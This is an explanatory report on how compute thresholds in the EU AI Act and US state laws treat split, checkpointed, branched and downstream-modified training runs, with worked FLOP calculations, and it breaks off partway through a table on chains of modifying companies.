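# How compute thresholds in AI rules count split, checkpointed and partial training runs

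## What a compute threshold counts, and how training comes in pieces

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of text, images or other data. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to a model only once the number of these calculations passes a fixed figure, called a compute threshold. Checking this is complicated in practice because almost no large model is trained in a single uninterrupted job. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, stop and restart it, return to a finished model months later, and build on models that somebody else trained. The total depends on which of these pieces the rule adds together.

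Compute thresholds count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week, or about 5,300 for ten weeks.

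All this arithmetic adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training and its developer stores as a file. At each step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For language models, the data comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A training run is one planned, continuous piece of this work, on one machine or many. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through, from which training can resume.

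### Why legislators count arithmetic

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. A developer can estimate its training compute much earlier, because the developer has to reserve chips and money before the run starts. Compute also helps predict what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add three advantages. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer who reduces compute to stay under a threshold, without changing methods, gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold does not affect most small firms. At what they call an optimistic rental price, they estimate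 that 10^25 operations take about $7 million of chip time and 10^26 about $70 million. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the more practical reason that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so only one threshold is needed.

Training compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Compute tracks prediction error, which tracks capability, which tracks risk, but each relationship is loose. Methods also improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, found that the link between capability and the compute of the main training run had weakened as developers moved effort into later training, data generated by other models, and longer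 reasoning when the model is in use. Both papers still treat thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, with tests of the model itself to follow. The filter fails if developers can lower the compute count by rearranging the same work.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One standard estimate starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

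The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but the amount is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's blocks (the "experts"), so P should include only the parameters active for each token.

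The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that training achieves. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

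By the first formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 64 days to do this, assuming 40% utilisation and the peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip that the European Commission uses in one of its calculations. If the developer trains the same model on 3 trillion more tokens some months later, that adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's stricter duties begin.

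The same example works for laws that set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP if the compute figures are ten times larger. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens uses 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on another 10 trillion tokens adds 1.8 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, above the threshold.

These totals are exact so that any difference between two results comes from the counting rule and not from the estimate. Real totals are less certain. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A real model estimated at 8% above a threshold would be well within that margin of error, so its developer could dispute the measurement before disputing how the law applies.

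Neither formula has a term for where the chips are, who owns them, which account paid for them, or how many times the work stopped. N is 4,096 whether the chips are all in one building or split evenly between Ireland and Texas. A slow connection between the two sites may leave chips waiting, which lowers U and raises L, but the same 15 trillion tokens still pass through the same 100 billion parameters. A legislator who wants location, ownership, payment or interruptions to matter, or not to matter, has to write that into the rule.

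### How training comes in pieces

Developers most commonly divide training across chips, because a model of this size does not fit on one. In the common 16-bit format, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model fill about 200 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, and training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes several ways to divide the work. Model parallelism gives each chip some of the network's layers, and each chip passes its results to the chip that holds the next layers. To keep the later chips from sitting idle, engineers split each batch of data into micro-batches and send them through one after another. Tensor parallelism divides a single layer among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results at every step, so it needs the fastest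 connections. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips.

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the data. A copy may sit on one chip or be split across a group of chips. After each step, the chips combine their corrections to the weights so that all the copies stay the same. Large runs mix these methods. The 4,096 chips in the example might form 128 groups of 32, each group holding one full copy of the model and processing a 128th of the tokens.

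Each of those groups performs about 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. But the developer has trained one model, not 128 small ones, because every group's work goes into the same set of weights at every step. Decentralised training, in which the groups sit in different cities and exchange their corrections less often over ordinary or long-distance networks, also produces one model. In that arrangement, though, a cloud company that hosts one of the groups sees only that group's 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

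Training also comes in pieces over time, partly because machines break. Erben and colleagues report that a chip failed about every three hours during Llama 3 training, and they put the interval at about half an hour for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Developers therefore save checkpoints during training and reload the latest one after a failure. Suppose the run stops after 5 trillion tokens, having used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and then resumes for the other 10 trillion, which take 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Both stretches contribute to the finished weights, so the total is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who restarted the count whenever training resumed would record only 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the finished model, and could make that figure as small as they liked by restarting often enough.

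The two formulas can give slightly different totals when a run restarts from a checkpoint. If the machines fail an hour after the last checkpoint, the developer has to redo that hour's work. A log of chip time includes both hours, while a count of the tokens behind the final weights includes only one. Erben and colleagues put the loss from failures in the Llama 3 run at about 1% of utilisation, so the difference is too small to change whether many runs cross a threshold.

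Technically, a developer resumes training after a crash the same way they train a finished model further months later, by loading the saved weights and continuing. The later training may use the same method on newer data, like the 3 trillion tokens in the example. It may also be fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Engineers call the large first stage pre-training and the rest post-training, but the weights file doesn't show where one ends and the other begins.

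A developer can train several models from one checkpoint. Suppose it takes the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP model and trains two versions from it, one on 3 trillion tokens of computer code and one on 3 trillion tokens of scientific text. Each version has a lineage, the chain of earlier weights from which its own weights descend, and the compute along each lineage adds up to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has used only 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP altogether. Adding the two models' totals gives 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP because that sum counts the shared training twice. The compute used to produce one model therefore differs from the compute the company has used, and the gap grows with every branch.

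A different company may do the next stretch of training, since many developers publish their weights and anyone with enough chips can download them and continue. If company A trains the model to 9.0 × 10^24 and publishes it, and company B adds the 3 trillion tokens, the lineage total is the same as before, 1.08 × 10^25. But B has done only 1.8 × 10^24 of that, and neither company has crossed the threshold by its own work. B can measure the use of its own chips but has no logs from A's, so it depends on what A has disclosed for the larger part of the total. B can use the first formula if A has published its parameter and token counts, but if A has published only the weights, B knows P and has to guess D.

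Developers can also make one model from several. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Averaging two models of 100 billion parameters takes a few hundred billion operations, less than a trillionth of the compute that went into either. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's weights need not be derived from the teacher's, but the student still benefits from the compute that went into the teacher. For a merged or distilled model, applying either formula to the last step alone gives a small number, and how much of the earlier compute should be added depends on the rule.

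### Where the lines stand

The EU uses two thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text, will normally count as a general-purpose AI model. This is an indicative criterion set by the European Commission, and in the Commission's own examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count. The second threshold is in the AI Act itself, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones. Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" unless the provider can rebut the presumption. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 gave companies more time on other parts of the Act but did not defer these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments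 Enter Into Force*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, introduced it by requiring developers to report to the federal government on models above that level. California then adopted the same number in its statute on frontier models, and New York has also enacted it.

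| Rule | Threshold | What begins above it | Example model at 9.0 × 10^24 | The same model at 1.08 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Above | Above |
| EU, general-purpose model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Below | Above |
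| California; New York (enacted) | 10^26 operations | Duties for developers of frontier models | Below | Below |

### What a counting rule has to settle

Anyone who drafts or applies such a rule has to settle which operations count, towards which model, by whom, and over what period.

Expert advice on which operations to count has changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute (the largest case they knew of among general models was about 14%), and that measuring again after every fine-tune would burden many small developers. The EU's legislators had already chosen a cumulative count that includes later stages. By 2025 Heim, with Erben and colleagues, was recommending that all computation that directly updates the final model's weights should count unless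 there is a clear reason to exclude it. In the meantime, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. Measuring again after minor fine-tunes could still burden small developers, but later training can no longer be assumed to be too small to matter. Adding 20% to the example model's 9.0 × 10^24 operations takes it over the threshold.

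When training branches, the total depends on whether the tally follows one lineage or the whole project. Following one lineage puts the code model and the science model at 1.08 × 10^25 each. Following the whole project gives 1.26 × 10^25, and the drafter then has to say whether failed experiments count. Erben and colleagues would exclude them, arguing that the lessons from failed experiments help the field in general more than any one model.

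A rule that counts only each company's own operations would leave both A and B below the EU threshold. If the rule instead adds up all the compute used to produce the weights, it would have to specify which company bears the duties for the total. B is the natural candidate because it made the model that crossed the threshold, although it did only a sixth of the computing.

The counting period matters most for models that stay in service for a long time. If counting stops at release, the 100-billion-parameter model stays at 9.0 × 10^24 however long its developer keeps training it. If counting continues, the model crosses 10^25 after about 1.7 trillion more tokens, a little more than halfway through the second round of training.

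## The European Union: one provider, one model, one running total

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk depend on Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, which remains in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 51*.

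The Act does not define "cumulative". The closest it comes is Recital 111, in the preamble, which counts computation from all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). This rules out counting only the longest run or only the latest one. But neither the recital nor the provision that uses the word makes clear whether a resumed run continues the old model or begins a new one.

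The European Commission gives its answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. Providers may disagree with that answer, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

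### Later training belongs to the same model

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model after that counts as work on the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers keep reworking their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

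A provider's own checkpoints are therefore not new models. In the running example, the weights after 5, 15 and 18 trillion tokens are all stages of one model. If the provider releases the model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it on another 3 trillion tokens months later, the total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the later version has a new name.

The annex to the guidelines also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a model starts from, so a provider cannot lower the total by moving the starting point. Small experimental runs can come before the large run, so a provider might call the first 5 trillion tokens an experiment and start counting at the sixth trillion. The 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP used for the "experiment" would still count, and the total would again be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The count restarts only if the provider starts again from random weights.

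The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so it clearly counts training after the first release. A provider could argue that the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 exclude that training, but the Commission's reading seems better. The recital lists what the total "includes", so the list need not be complete. The extra training also takes place before the updated weights are deployed.

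The lifecycle rule can also help a provider. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this transition period to the model's entire lifecycle. If the provider released the example model in June 2025 and resumed training in late 2026, it would seem to keep the later deadline, because the result would still count as the same model. A competitor that trained a similar model from scratch in 2026 would not get the later deadline.

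### Which operations count

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the total includes only compute that directly contributes to weight updates. To test whether a model has passed 10^25, the provider counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have two correct totals. The table applies the broader definition.

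| Work | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training behind existing weights that the model starts from or absorbs | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
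| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

The treatment of discarded samples can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Suppose a developer uses a 100-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of practice problems, keeps the best tenth and trains on it. Generating text takes only the forward pass, two of the usual six operations, so generating the problems uses 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the remaining 500 billion tokens uses another 3.0 × 10^23. With the original 9.0 × 10^24, the total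 is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If only the kept samples counted, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

If the developer published those 500 billion tokens, it could argue that under the exception for public data, none of the compute used to generate them counts, which would lower the total to 9.3 × 10^24. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may look just like other public data. That reason makes sense for text collected from the web, where nobody can tell which pages a model wrote, but little sense for text the developer generated itself. The annex has no special rule for that case.

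Recomputed activations matter mainly to developers who estimate compute from chip use. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the computer needs them again when it works backward to correct the weights. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual six operations per parameter per token to eight. Counting every operation the chips performed would then give 1.2 × 10^25 for the example model instead of 9.0 × 10^24. The provider can subtract the extra operations because they save memory without adding to what the model learns.

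The research exclusion covers compute that improves a model only through what people learn from the experiments. A developer may train fifty small models to find a better learning schedule and count none of that compute. If weights from one of those runs or private data from an experiment go into the final model, the compute used to produce them counts.

The annex is less clear about reinforcement learning. Compute used to train the reward model, which scores the main model's answers, does not count. The annex does not specifically mention compute used to generate those answers, which can total many tokens. But the answers are a kind of non-public synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities, so this compute probably counts under the general rule.

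### Adding up chips and sites

Providers may use either of the two formulas in the previous section, or any other method. Under the guidelines, if the number of chips changes during a run, the provider applies the chip formula to each period in which the number stays the same, then adds the results.

Suppose the developer trains the example model on 2,048 H100 chips in Ireland and 2,048 in Texas, still at 40% utilisation. After 40 days the Texas site drops out, and the Irish chips complete the training in a little under 49 more days. The first phase uses 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the second uses 3.4 × 10^24. The total is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what a single site would have used for the same work.

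If the sites have different chips, the provider uses an average of the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. With 2,048 H100s and 2,048 A100s, the average is about 650 trillion FLOP per second. Operations performed in Texas count towards the EU threshold just as those performed in Ireland do.

An operation also counts the same at any numerical precision. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles the peak speed of an H100, so the example run would take about 32 days instead of 64, with the same number of operations. A provider using the chip formula therefore has to enter the 8-bit peak speed. Entering the 16-bit speed with the shorter running time would give only 4.5 × 10^24, half the real total.

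### Estimates close to the threshold

The European Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so if the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, the real total can be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. After the second round of training, the estimate is 1.08 × 10^25 and the range is about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. Both ranges include the threshold, as does the range around any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

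The guidelines tie notification to the estimated value and do not require a safety margin. A provider that honestly estimates 9.0 × 10^24 does not have to notify and one that estimates 1.08 × 10^25 does, although in either case the real figure could be on the other side of the threshold. The 30% tolerance allows for uncertainty in the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

A provider could still be tempted to pick the method that gives the lower number. If the two standard methods differed by their average gap, one might give 1.08 × 10^25 and the other 7.7 × 10^24. A provider that had only the lower figure could report it in good faith, but one that had both would struggle to do so, because the higher figure is just outside the 30% margin around the lower one. The Commission also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and it could examine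 that record in a dispute.

### When the provider has to notify

Article 52(1) of the Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. Providers usually know before the model crosses the threshold, because they have to reserve chips before they can use them. The guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they notify the Commission then, and if it is below, they keep monitoring actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

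For the example model, the notification deadline depends on what the provider planned. If the provider planned from the start to train on 15 trillion tokens, pause, and then train on 3 trillion more, its first estimate should have been 1.08 × 10^25. It would have to notify within two weeks of making that estimate, and the pause would not change the deadline.

If the provider originally planned to train on only the first 15 trillion tokens, its estimate was 9.0 × 10^24 and it did not have to notify. Suppose it then approves the extra training on 1 March and reserves 4,096 chips from 1 April. At the same speed as before, the model passes 10^25 on 8 April and finishes training on 13 April. The provider has known since 1 March that this would happen, so it must notify by 15 March. If the two weeks started only when the model passed 10^25, the deadline would be 22 April, nine days after training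 ended.

The start of the two-week notification period is harder to determine when a provider approves training in smaller steps. It might approve 1 trillion tokens, which takes the model to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, look at the results, and then approve another trillion, which takes it to 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A budget that already covered both steps would be good evidence that the provider could foresee this. Without one, the period might start only with the second approval. Erben and colleagues note that companies need more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty.

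In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, so 1.08 × 10^25 becomes 1.1 × 10^25, and describes the calculation. Providers submit the notification through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that summarises the rules. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission itself can classify the model and impose a fine. The duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition.

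A provider can also argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far the total exceeds the threshold, which should help a provider whose model is only 8% above it. The provider has to prove its case, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't support the argument, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. If the provider succeeds, it has to notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially, as they could after another long round of training.

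### Training that the developer abandons

The rules are less clear when a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose it continues training the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP model on 1.5 trillion tokens of new data, using 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and dislikes the result. It deletes those weights, returns to the earlier checkpoint and trains on 1 trillion different tokens, using 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The training that led to the final weights used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while all the training since the start of pre-training used 1.05 × 10^25. The total is above 10^25 FLOP even though no single version of the model took that much compute to train.

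There is a good argument for not counting the abandoned training. That training changed weights that no longer exist, and the final model would be the same without it. The developer learned that the data was bad, which is close to the lessons learnt by humans that the annex excludes. The annex also excludes failed experiments with synthetic data when the developer discards the results.

The lifecycle rule supports counting the abandoned round, because all later development by the provider belongs to the same model. Recital 111 also refers to activities *intended* to improve capabilities, and the developer intended the round to improve the model. The treatment of synthetic data also supports counting it, since samples count even when the developer throws them away.

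The most sensible distinction seems to be between abandoning a failed attempt and choosing among planned versions. If the developer tried one dataset, found that it did not work and went back, the first attempt contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, and 9.6 × 10^24 is the better figure. If it planned from the start to train three versions and keep the best, the two rejected versions are much more like the 90 discarded samples and should count, because the developer needed them to make the choice. Chip logs might look the same in both cases, so a provider would have to rely on its plans from the time.

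A similar problem arises when the developer keeps both branches. Suppose two versions are trained from the 9.0 × 10^24 checkpoint, one on a trillion tokens of code and the other on a trillion tokens of scientific text. Each version took 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train, including the shared checkpoint, and the two together took 1.02 × 10^25. The lifecycle rule treats them as one model, which suggests a single total over the threshold. But the science training did not improve the code version, and the annex counts compute that contributed to capabilities. The guidelines do not address this case, so a provider would be wise to ask the Commission before relying on the lower number.

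Going back to a checkpoint does not cancel a duty that has already begun. If the abandoned round had used the full 3 trillion tokens, the provider would have had to notify when it planned the round. The guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the provider later deletes the weights. The provider could still argue that the model it kept lacks high-impact capabilities.

### When several organisations train together

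Suppose three universities train one model on their own machines, each performing 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each is well below the threshold alone, but the model's total of 1.08 × 10^25 exceeds it. When a consortium has a model developed for it and puts it on the market, the European Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts. Either way, one body has to notify based on the model's total, so the coordinator needs compute records from every member before training starts.

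The rule works best for a formal consortium with a contract and a lead partner. A loose network of volunteers who contribute chips over the internet may have no clear coordinator, which makes the rule harder to apply. The guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, so the provider would most likely be the group or person that releases the weights.

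Hiring a contractor does not split the total either. If a company trains a model to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and pays a contractor to train it on the last 3 trillion tokens, the contractor's compute counts towards the same model because the work is done on the company's behalf. But a firm that continues the training for its own purposes becomes a provider only if it passes a separate test based on a third of the original compute.

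### Enforcement and the review of the threshold

The text of the guidelines appears to be the one from 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the content it describes matches the 2025 document and the Commission's publication page lists only one edition, dated 18 July 2025. Several cross-references in that edition give the wrong paragraph number. For example, the reference for the meaning of "training compute" is to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement, but the definition is in paragraph 118.

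The Commission has begun to use its enforcement powers cautiously. In late August 2026 it asked companies for information about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean that any company has broken the rules. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers where those fall short. Such discussions are the obvious place for a provider with an unclear training history to settle how to count its compute.

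The threshold may change before anyone tests these questions in court. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to keep up with technology, and the Commission can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. The Commission listed the review among its priorities for the year in an internal note from early 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

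Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put the example model well below it, but the same questions would apply to a model ten times larger. The counting rules are in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw without a delegated act. It has already changed one number that way. The consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as the level for a general-purpose model, and the final text raised it to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

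## The European Union: when another company continues the training

The lifecycle rule does not cover an independent company that downloads the finished weights and continues the training for its own purposes. Recital 97 of the AI Act states that modifying an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes the new model's provider.

In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a company that modifies another company's model counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, under which an overhaul that changes a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. The Commission calls the company making the changes a downstream modifier. It will normally count as a provider if the modification used more than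 a third of the original model's training compute.

In the running example, company B's extra 3 trillion tokens take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20% of the 9.0 × 10^24 that company A used. To meet the one-third criterion, B would have to use more than 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which means training on more than 5 trillion tokens. Orrick points out that the criterion covers only downstream companies, so it would not apply if A, the original developer, did the extra training itself.

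Many developers keep their weights private and let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, which can make it unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission would assess such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. Suppose B pays for its 3 trillion tokens of training through A's interface. If the Commission regards A as the modifier, A's total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 and A has to notify. If it regards B as the modifier, B has added only 20%, and A's total stays at 9.0 × 10^24.

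### Why the Commission chose a fraction

Training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Three trillion tokens take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP with a 10-billion-parameter model and 1.8 × 10^24 with a 100-billion-parameter one. A fixed threshold between those figures would make only the second company a provider, although both did the same training on the same data. With a fraction, the size of the model cancels out:

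(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

If the number of active parameters stays the same, a modifier therefore meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission wanted to treat models of all sizes equally and avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

The fraction corrects for the size of the model but not for how many tokens the original developer trained it on. If A had stopped after 5 trillion tokens, B's 3 trillion would be 60% of the original and B would be a provider. One of the Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another company could train it on 12 trillion more without exceeding a third.

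The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and downstream companies need to know about it. It would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. But the Commission gives no calculation to justify setting the threshold at a third rather than a quarter or a half. It expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first, and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls it "quite high".

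The fraction is harder to calculate because the Commission defines training compute in two ways. Suppose B also uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private practice problems for its training. B has then used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP altogether, about 37% of A's figure, but only 1.8 × 10^24 of that updated the weights. Under the narrower definition, used for ordinary models, B's share is still 20%. Under the broader definition, used for systemic risk, the finished model's total is 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP.

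### What the new provider has to do

For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. If B trains on 5.5 trillion tokens, it uses 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to update the weights and becomes a provider. It has to document its own training, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used. If B is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative there. B can skip the documentation and the representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, but it still needs the copyright policy and summary.

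These lighter duties would not be enough for B in this case, because the annex to the guidelines counts the compute used to train inherited weights, which brings the total for B's model to 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. As the model's provider, B would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines discuss modifiers of systemic-risk models only where the original already had that classification, and the Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. For an original below 10^25 FLOP, the same duties seem to follow from the general rule on cumulative compute.

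B's duties therefore change abruptly at 5 trillion tokens. If B stops there, the model's training has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but B has not exceeded the one-third threshold. If B trains slightly longer, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

### A model above 10^25 without a new provider

Under B's original plan of 3 trillion tokens, training the finished model takes a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. But A is responsible only for its own model, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and B adds too little compute to meet the one-third criterion. On the numbers alone, neither company has systemic-risk duties for the finished model.

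This can happen only if the original model is fairly close to the threshold. If the original's training compute is C, a modifier can add up to C/3 and stay within the criterion, so the total is at most 4C/3. That is greater than 10^25 only if C is greater than 7.5 × 10^24. If C itself is greater than 10^25, the original developer already has systemic-risk duties. The gap therefore affects original models whose training compute is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25.

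| Original model | Addition needed to reach 10^25 | Largest addition within one-third | Largest total without a new provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.33 × 10^24 | 9.33 × 10^24 |
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.67 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 3.33 × 10^24 | 1.33 × 10^25 |

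These figures are arithmetic on the text of the guidelines, not decisions by the Commission.

One of the Commission's reasons for the criterion does not work well in this range. The Commission argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This suggests that the original provider can account for smaller modifications in its own assessment. But A's model is below 10^25, so A doesn't have to assess systemic risk.

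The gap is small after one modification, since the total can't go above 1.33 × 10^25, not much more than the Commission's 30% margin for estimates already allows. It is more worrying if several companies modify the same model in turn.

### A chain of modifiers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it. Three independent companies then continue the training one after another, and each adds 30% of the total compute used up to that point.

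| Company | Compute added | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5.0 × 10^24 | – | – | 5.0 × 10^24 |
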